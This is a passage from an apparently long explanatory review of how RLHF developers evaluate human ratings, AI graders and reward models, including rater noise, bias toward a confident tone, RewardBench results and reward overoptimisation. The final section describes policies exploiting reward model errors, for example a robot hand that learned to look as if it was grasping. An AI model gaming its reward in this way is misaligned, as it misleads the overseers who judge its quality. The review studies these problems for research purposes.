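Noise, lasting disagreement and the lack of a strict preference each call for a different response from the developer, who could average out the noise, offer different answers to users who disagree, and ask users without a strict preference for more detail. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous votes can't separate these cases, that repeating questions measures lasting disagreement, and that letting people decline to choose measures how often they have no strict preference. In their simulations, a rule that used only the votes did little better than chance at picking the right response, while one that also used repeated questions and the option to decline picked it reliably.

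The tests used only synthetic data, and the proof assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of her first, given her tastes. Real raters may remember what they chose and repeat it, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. A developer could reduce this risk by waiting a few weeks before repeating a question, if the same raters are still available.

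## Human raters and AI graders as the standard of correctness

Developers can't tell from preference data whether a choice reflects what the rater wants or a mistake, so they have to decide which judgements to count as correct. They usually treat the rater's choice as correct, or the majority's choice if several people saw the same pair of answers. They then use these choices to check reward models and AI graders (language models that score or compare other models' outputs in place of human raters).

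### From a click to a label

A company that buys preference data first agrees on instructions with the firm that supplies the raters, and outsiders rarely see those instructions. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, the question-answering model that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, but later deleted them. He describes a typical contract as worth about $500,000 and says the company throws away much of the first batches because it is still working out what it wants.

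The rating form also affects the data. Raters for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so they had to favour one answer, while visitors to Chatbot Arena can declare a tie. Before training, developers usually discard everything except which answer won, as they do with rankings.

When several raters judge the same pair, developers often take a majority vote. The usual argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on juries. If one answer really is better and each rater independently picks it 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three raters is right 90 per cent of the time and a majority of five 94 per cent. Disagreement is then noise, and more raters would remove it. But adding raters does not correct a mistake they all share. And if 80 per cent of people prefer a detailed answer and 20 per cent a brief one, neither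 answer is better for everybody, and keeping only the majority's choice discards the information that users' preferences differ.

### How often raters agree

In early RLHF projects, two raters typically chose the same answer in about 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. Tossing coins would give 50 per cent, but the raters were more reliable than this makes them sound. If each rater picks the better answer with probability p, two raters agree with probability

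p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 60 per cent therefore corresponds to raters who are right about 72 per cent of the time, and agreement of 75 per cent to raters who are right about 85 per cent. The same agreement rates would appear if no rater made mistakes but their tastes were split 72 to 28 or 85 to 15.

Raters agree more about some qualities than about others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, hired crowdworkers to check 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.94 for whether the model had refused the request, which anyone can see at a glance, but 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to check. (An AC1 of 0.64 doesn't mean 64 per cent agreement. If raters marked a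 fifth of the texts as wrong, it would mean that they agreed about 76 per cent of the time.)

Hosking and colleagues also included answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these lower than the genuine answers over 97 per cent of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although replying to the wrong request doesn't make an answer false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick overall impression and let it influence their other judgements.

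Even if raters agree with each other, any one of them may answer the same question differently next month. Researchers found inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms across similar requests, not identical ones, and Saravanan and colleagues repeated questions only in simulations.

### The pull of a confident tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether style affects judgements of fact. They gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in 1,500 of the resulting answers, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

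The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent when models were told to be cautious.

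Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between overall quality ratings and assertiveness. A confident tone may raise the ratings, or good answers may seem confident, and the experiment doesn't show which. In a separate analysis, refusals lowered the overall score most and factual errors much less. A reward model trained on overall scores would therefore learn little about accuracy and might learn to reward confidence. As preliminary evidence that this happens, they report that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings.

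The researchers acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023. The result still matters for majority voting because a confident tone can sway many raters the same way, so they can all agree on a false answer.

### What SEAL measured

If some labels are wrong, a reward model that has learned the raters' general standard should sometimes disagree with them. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happens, using a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers and two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, only one of which had trained on the dataset. Training raised the share of pairs in which the model scored the human's choice higher from 57 to 74 per cent. In the other 26 per cent, the trained model preferred the answer the human had rejected, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance".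 In 8 per cent of all pairs, the model without this training agreed with the human and the trained one did not.

The paper's abstract ties the 26 per cent to pairs on which AI labellers disagreed with people, but the figure in the analysis covers the whole dataset. It measures disagreement, so either side could be wrong. If two raters agree 60 to 75 per cent of the time because each makes random mistakes, a reward model that always picked the better answer would still contradict 15 to 28 per cent of individual labels. Noise in the labels could therefore account for much or even all of the 26 per cent.

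Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73 per cent of pairs, the labels gave no reason to prefer either answer, and the researchers' own checks confirmed that the two answers were often indistinguishable. Where the labels did favour one answer, they matched the human's preference in 86 per cent of the pairs where both reward models agreed with the human, but in only 34 per cent of the pairs where both disagreed.

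Separately trained models rejected the same labels, which suggests that many of the disputed labels are mistakes. But the models would also agree if they had picked up the same bias from similar text. Revel and colleagues couldn't test for this because they didn't have the models' training text, and they warn that using one language model to judge another risks circularity. They also found some evidence of errors by the reward model. When they had a language model rewrite 1 per cent of the pairs in a different style, the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell to 71 per cent, and changes in how positive the text sounded predicted which pairs it now got wrong.

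### What a rating is for

Whether a disputed label is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide, as a jury or a small legislature does.

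| Role of the raters | What the three who disagree mean for the developer | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Somebody has misread the company's view, and the designers can overrule either side | People who judge as the designers do |
| Evidence about a fact | The three are probably wrong, if all ten judged independently | People with relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community | Perhaps 30 per cent of the community is not offended | A representative sample, or people who know the community well |
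| Authority | The three lost a vote, which is binding if the procedure was fair | A random, representative sample |

How anyone could test the raters also depends on their role. If the raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can label a sample themselves and compare, but no result could show that the designers are wrong, because their judgement is the standard by definition. If the raters provide evidence about a drug dose, "the raters are right" is an empirical claim that a pharmacist can check. If the raters have authority, the claim is about legitimacy rather than accuracy, and a critic can only ask whether the developer was fair in choosing them and in treating their votes.

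Coyne finds all three roles in the research literature, usually without an explicit defence. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time, though not as a strict rule. In its 2022 project, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

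Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting ratings. If a developer wants to know what the public finds offensive but dismisses raters who disagree with its staff, the ratings will reflect the staff's views instead. A company could also appear less responsible for harm by claiming that representative raters made a decision when it had trained them to copy its own view. Vague instructions can also leave the raters' role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this instruction doesn't specify whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own judgement. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement between raters. A developer could test this by telling half of the raters which standard to apply and comparing agreement in the two groups.

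Coyne recommends collecting data separately for each question, using knowledgeable raters for drug doses, a sample of the community for offensiveness, the designers' own taste for tone, and a representative body for whether to take sides in political controversies. The developer still has to decide how much each set of ratings counts in the final reward. Coyne accepts this but replies that a single combined rating already contains such weights, which nobody chose.

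The authority role is the hardest to defend, because the company picks the raters, writes the questions and pays for the answers. Coyne compares the arrangement to a government that sets up an independent agency and then does not interfere with it, but the comparison works only if the company accepts decisions it dislikes.

### The case for varied raters

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that developers should recruit raters with different backgrounds for both accuracy and fairness. They draw on philosophers of science such as Helen Longino and Paul Feyerabend, who held that people notice the blind spots in a view mainly by comparing it with other views. For example, primatologists explained social hierarchies mostly by what males did, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

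González Barman and colleagues argue that letting people's moral and political values into the process need not make the result less objective. They draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that no sharp line separates scientific values from other values, and that objectivity doesn't require excluding those other values. People can be objective by taking a balanced position across a range of values, or by reaching a conclusion through open discussion in a diverse group.

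This is a good argument for variety, but it only partly fits RLHF. Raters who click alone never hear each other's reasons, so they have no discussion. Averaging their choices can also erase the variety, as happened with the divided populations in the previous section. The experiments on varied feedback that the pluralists cite used trainers who differed in skill and reliability, not in values. Variety corrects errors that differ between groups, so it would not correct a preference for a confident tone if every group shares it. Variety also lowers agreement, so a developer who measures quality by agreement may remove the raters that pluralists want to add.

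### Checking a grader against the raters

AI graders are much cheaper than people, and developers use them to compare models, filter training data and supply rewards. To validate a grader, they collect several human ratings for each item in a sample, combine each item's ratings into one "gold label", and measure how often the grader matches these labels. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice, lists correlation with human judgements as common evidence that a grader is valid.

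Testing a grader against human labels can show that it predicts what raters will say. Concluding from this that the grader is right is circular, because it assumes that the raters were right. If the raters trusted confident answers too readily, a grader with the same weakness would match them more often than one that checked the facts. A model may even supply most of the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people scored only 15 of the 54 items in its code-quality test, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. After validation, most developers treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

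Correcting a grader's bias raises the same difficulty. Many graders favour long answers, and a developer can adjust for length statistically. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the adjustment improved results on LLMBar, where the human labels don't favour length, but worsened them on SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores. On Nectar, a dataset with seven answers to each request, the adjustment lowered the share of the two best answers that the method found from 58 to 52 per cent. The ranking treated as correct there came from GPT-4, which itself favours detail. Whether a preference for length counts as an error therefore depends on the dataset's standard, and a developer needs more than the grader's verdicts to decide whether to remove it.

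### Items with more than one defensible rating

Anyone who uses gold labels also assumes that each item has one correct rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this is often false. A comment may be toxic in one cultural setting and harmless in another, so a careful rater could defend either answer. If the form accepts only yes or no, the rater has to pick one, and an AI grader may pick the other.

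Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear cases and 40 are ambiguous, and raters who have to choose call all 40 ambiguous comments "not toxic". Grader A gets 50 of the clear cases right and calls all the ambiguous comments "not toxic". Grader B gets all 60 clear cases right but calls half of the ambiguous comments "toxic".

| | Matches the gold label | Gives a defensible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
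| Grader B | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The standard test picks A, although only A makes real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The grader chosen by the standard method performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one chosen with the fuller ratings. This comparison assumes that the fuller ratings are the better standard, which seems reasonable, but it still relies on a human standard.

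### How many human labels a grader can save

Even when every item has a correct answer, a grader that is usually right can rank models wrongly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the ranking can reverse completely. For example, a grader might know the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and models X and Y might get those 80 right and some of the others too.

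| | Right where the grader is wrong | True score | Score from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5 of 20 | 85 | 95 |
| Model Y | 10 of 20 | 90 | 90 |

When a model is right and the grader is wrong, the grader marks the model's answer as an error. In the extreme case, the two always give the same answer when both are wrong, and the grader marks it as correct, so the better model gets the lower score. Real cases are less extreme. Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models using labels from Llama 3 70B, which answered 79 per cent of a well-known multiple-choice test correctly. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

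If a grader agrees with the truth on a share r of a model's answers, the model's score can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Two models are certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at 85 per cent agreement. To guarantee the correct ranking of two models that are two points apart, the grader would need more than 99 per cent agreement on each.

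Developers can correct the grader with a few human labels. They let it score a large number of answers, have people score a small random sample of the same kind, and add the average difference:

estimate = average grader score + average of (human score − grader score) on the sample

This removes the bias however poor the grader is, but a poor grader leaves the estimate noisy. With unlimited grader scores and the best possible weighting, the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades. In that case, 500 human labels combined with grader scores give, at best, an estimate as precise as 1,000 human labels alone.

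Suppose a model and its grader each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. The grader marks 18 per cent of the model's answers as wrong, but half of those are right. Here ρ² is about 0.39, so using the grader reduces the number of labels the developer needs only from 1,000 to about 610. The theorem covers any cheap substitute for ground-truth labels, including labels from crowdworkers who stand in for experts. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw the number of labels needed fall by more than half, and only when the strongest models of the time graded much weaker ones.

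### The case for using graders anyway

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defends the use of AI graders on practical grounds, since human ratings are slow and expensive, and disagreement between raters makes results hard to reproduce when evaluation has to run continuously. It also says that graders match people well enough on many open-ended tasks, though this agreement is measured against the same human labels. *LLJ Cards* describes a kind of experiment that gives better evidence, in which researchers train a model on a grader's feedback and then have people judge the result. Coyne reports that in early studies, training on AI feedback did about as well on benchmarks as training on human feedback, or better.

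Recent measurements only partly support the claim that graders are consistent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, rerunning an unchanged set of tests usually changed the result by at most one case, though the paper did not measure this variation properly. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reversed 8 per cent of its verdicts at a setting that lets its output vary. *LFQA-HP-1M* showed that graders also produce some cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Even perfect consistency would not show that a grader is correct, because it could make the same mistake every time.

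Human evaluation is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on business decisions, considers human evaluation best for open-ended tasks but acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Its organisers will also lose access to their experts over time, so adding newer models will eventually mean repeating the whole study. An AI grader, by contrast, can be kept the same from one model to the next.

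The claim that graders are good enough for ranking is strongest when the models differ widely or the grader is much better than all of them. It can also hold for models of similar quality. The limit of 2(1 − r) describes the worst case, in which the grader overrates one model and underrates the other. If it overrates every model by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But graders sometimes favour their own outputs, so a developer can't assume that the bias is equal. To check, she needs human labels for each new model.

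## Whether an accurate reward model trains a better system

Developers check a reward model much as they check an AI grader. They leave some human comparisons out of training and measure the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of those comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models, measures accuracy on 2,985 requests, each with one better and one worse answer. A developer who needs a reward model can pick one from near the top of its ranking.

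She then assumes that a more accurate reward model will train a better policy. To test this directly, she would have to do a full training run with each reward model, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting policies. The assumption may not hold, because, as Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra pointed out, success at one step of RLHF doesn't guarantee success at the next. They call this problem objective mismatch.

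The answer may also depend on how the developer uses the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy generates n responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the scores to update the policy.

### Ten reward models with damaged labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran the direct test with simulated preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model in turn then stood in for true human preference while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

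share achieved = (q(trained on the substitute) − q(start)) / (q(trained on the true reward) − q(start))

Here q is a policy's average true reward. If training on the true reward raises q from 2 to 6 and training on the substitute raises it from 2 to 5, the share is 75 per cent.

More accurate substitutes generally did better. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, where 1 means two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems harsh, but they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

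The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. Pairs of very good and middling answers worked better for PPO, while pairs of middling and poor answers worked better for best-of-n sampling. This is likely because PPO pushes the policy further, so most of the answers the reward model scores are good. Collecting five answers to each request instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

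This experiment probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. The substitutes differed from the true reward through random label errors, whereas real reward models can also share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers. All ten reward models and the policy also started from the same language model, Llama 3 8B, so the experiment didn't test different starting models.

### Tests with voters and benchmarks

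In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine leading reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 requests, and the reward model scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with a rejected one and trained the copy on these pairs with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on answers from the nine copies and a few unaltered models.

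The best new assistant scored 1216 on Arena's scale and the original scored 1178, which corresponds to the new one winning about 55 per cent of head-to-head votes. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, did not improve the assistant when used to train it.

Frick and colleagues looked for a measurement that takes little compute and would have predicted these results. They tried 12 measures in 12 domains, and the best predictor was accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena. Its correlation with the final scores reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of request, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. A reward model's success at ranking 20 well-known language models in the right order predicted almost nothing. Such a ranking averages over many answers and hides mistakes on individual pairs. The nine reward models' positions on RewardBench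 correlated negatively with the results.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine reward models. A correlation of 0.8 from nine cases is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. The search also covered dozens of combinations, some of which would look good by chance. The negative result for RewardBench is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems, because all nine models were among its high scorers and so had similar scores.

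*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*, with 1,865 requests, most of them new. In five of its six domains, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues tested 113 reward models on it, then had each one pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's accuracy on *RewardBench 2* and its results on this second task was 0.87. With so many reward models, this is strong evidence that accuracy is a good guide for best-of-n sampling.

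The *RewardBench 2* score was a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO, starting from an average of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Low-scoring reward models tended to give worse results, but above a modest level, extra accuracy made little difference. Suitable reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about 60.

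The reward model's origin did make a difference. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both further-trained versions of the same language model, yet reward models built from Llama Instruct trained Tulu badly, and even top scorers often failed to improve it. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Results also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different collections of requests. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the data and settings behind a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

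### Why flat scores slow training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, but the speed of training also depends on the gaps between them.

Suppose a policy answers a request with A, B or C, each a third of the time, and almost never with D, which is gibberish. Two reward models both rank the answers in the order A, B, C, D, so they are equally accurate.

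| | A | B | C | D | Chance of A after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out scores | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1 | 42.5% |
| Nearly flat scores | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −1 | 33.6% |

Policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average. In the simplest version, the push on an answer y is

push(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − average r)

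where π(y) is the chance that the policy writes y. With the spread-out scores, the average is 0.2 and A is 0.8 above it. With the nearly flat scores, the average is 0.98 and A is only 0.02 above it, so the push is 40 times weaker. After one step of the same size, the chance of A rises from 33.3 to 42.5 per cent in the first case and barely moves in the second. Both sets of scores run from −1 to 1, so putting them on a common scale wouldn't remove the difference. The second reward model spends nearly its whole range on an answer the policy never gives.

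Razin and colleagues measure flatness by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average score. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than an almost completely inaccurate one. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, because A wins under both reward models, however small its lead.

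In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as a stand-in for true preference. They trained five ordinary reward models to imitate it, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. This flat reward model was 100 per cent accurate, and its scores had a variance of 0.11. The ordinary model with the most spread-out scores had a variance of 0.63 and was 66 per cent accurate on the policy's own answers. Over six passes through the data, the flat model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, one of the imitations worked better than the true reward.

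After one pass, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation may not be typical, because the few reward models compared include one designed to be accurate but have low variance. The advantage of the imitations was temporary, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, which is known as overoptimisation.

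High variance doesn't guarantee quality either. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the largest increase in the true reward.

Which of the four reward models was best also depended on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but nearly equal scores to another's. This could partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results from reward models with a different starting point from the policy's, but a mismatch could also do harm in other ways.

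### Accuracy on reworded questions

A reward model can also score well on a benchmark for the wrong reasons. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts its result in a box, while every wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. Accuracy could drop from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, so some of the original score must have come from recognising the format.

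This was one of 28 changes to RewardBench, all intended to preserve which answer was better. Some were adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program, while others were ordinary typos and paraphrases. Accuracy fell substantially for all kinds of reward model, in many cases to below chance. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

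As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Its loss was

loss = (r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

where s is the answer's rating in the training data, y′ is the paraphrase, and α sets how much a difference between the two scores costs. The table compares this reward model with one trained in the standard way.

| RewardBench category | Original questions, standard | Original questions, with paraphrases | Altered questions, standard | Altered questions, with paraphrases |
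|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The new reward model was less accurate on the original RewardBench questions in every category, but more accurate on the altered ones in every category except safety. Wu and colleagues used each model to pick the best of 64 answers, then fine-tuned a policy on its picks. The new model gave better results, winning up to 59 per cent of comparisons, so a developer who chose between the two by RewardBench score would have picked the worse one. Because a language model judged the comparisons, the result needs confirming with human judges.

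### Preferences that come from the base model

Two reward models that are about equally accurate can score the same replies differently. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply. Tokens are the words and word fragments from which language models build text. The vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens for reward models built from Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built from Google's Gemma 2.

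Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built from Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the one built from Llama gave its highest score to "freedom". Common words tended to score higher than equally positive rare ones. Some words for minority groups scored near the bottom, possibly because they had appeared mostly in rejected answers during training. Reward models with similar positions on RewardBench tended to rank words similarly, so accuracy captures much of what they have in common. But the rankings also depended on the base model, the language model from which a developer builds the reward model.

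Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide evidence that these scores are not a quirk of using one-word answers, which are unlike the paragraphs that reward models usually judge. Using 54 versions of the question and word lists from psychology, they found that reward models built from Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

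The same pattern appeared in the language models before they became reward models. Christian and colleagues used DPO's formula for the implied reward to calculate the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, giving more weight to words the models were likely to use. "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

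They also trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and varied the source and amount of the data. The difference reappeared and was "surprisingly durable". Lambert and colleagues had suggested a similar experiment to test the presumption that a reward model contains only the preferences in the collected data, and the presumption failed in this one. The comparisons leave many scores undetermined, and the base model seems to help set them. A benchmark may not show this, because two reward models can agree on nearly all its pairs and still differ on questions it doesn't include.

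### How developers can use accuracy

Researchers still use accuracy as the standard measure of reward models, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* did in 2026. This is reasonable for best-of-n sampling, as long as the test requests resemble those users will send.

For reinforcement learning, accuracy is better suited to ruling out poor reward models than to choosing among good ones. Malik and colleagues call a good score necessary but not sufficient for strong training. A developer can build several candidates from her own starting model, discard the inaccurate ones, and check the rest on reworded questions and on their weakest categories. *RewardBench 2* also tests the gaps between scores, using questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit when the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps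 among the right ones. The word lists that Christian and colleagues used in 2026 can reveal some preferences that come with a base model.

These checks take far less compute than training a policy with every candidate, but the developer still needs a trial run with each of the last two or three. Public leaderboards can't show the reward variance on her own policy's answers, so she has to measure it herself and repeat the measurement as training changes what the policy writes.

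## What happens when a system is optimised against its reward

Training changes the answers a reward model has to score, so a reward model that was accurate at the start may be wrong by the end. Training also moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, including those scored highly by mistake. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, real quality usually rises with the score for a while. If training continues, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

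### The gold reward model

By 2022, developers had often noticed overoptimisation, but measuring it carefully would have required a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the one the gold model scored higher in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers really improved.

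They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The distance d is its square root. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 answers gives a distance of about 1.9. Two formulas fitted the gold score R, counted from the starting policy's average:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

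In the first formula, α is the rate at which true quality rises at the start, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 |

The true score peaks at a distance of 5, and at 10 the policy is no better than when it started. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see it rise all the way. In practice, she couldn't reach this peak by sampling, because she would have to pick the best of about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2. But β is larger for small proxies, and when β is 0.25 the peak comes at a distance of 2, or about 150 answers. The true score also peaks and falls in reinforcement learning, where the policy moves much further from its starting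 point for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Policy size mattered less than they had expected, since a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in true quality. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally, then answers that score 2 points higher on the proxy are on average 1 point better. Average quality rises by less than the score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length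 after extra length stops helping.

### Human ratings and the gold model

In this experiment, the true score is the gold model's output, so the gold model is right by definition. This was a reasonable way to make the measurement affordable, but it leaves out errors in human judgement. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, and they warn that reward models tend to make similar errors. If the proxy and the gold model both gave higher scores to a confident tone, a policy that grew more confident would raise both scores, and this would count as progress in the experiment.

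Later researchers mostly kept this setup. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used it to test whether several reward models together resist overoptimisation better than one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic setups, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to track training as it happens. Its own more realistic experiment used GPT-4o in place of people. Wen and colleagues add that a reward model's accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimisation, so a developer can't rely on accuracy to find the peak.

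There is therefore little direct evidence about the shape of the curve under human ratings, but the only obstacle to collecting it is cost. Raters could compare answers from ten stages of a training run with answers from the starting policy. With 1,000 votes per stage, each win rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The total of 10,000 votes is fewer than Frick and colleagues collected on Chatbot Arena to compare their finished assistants.

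### What the KL penalty protects

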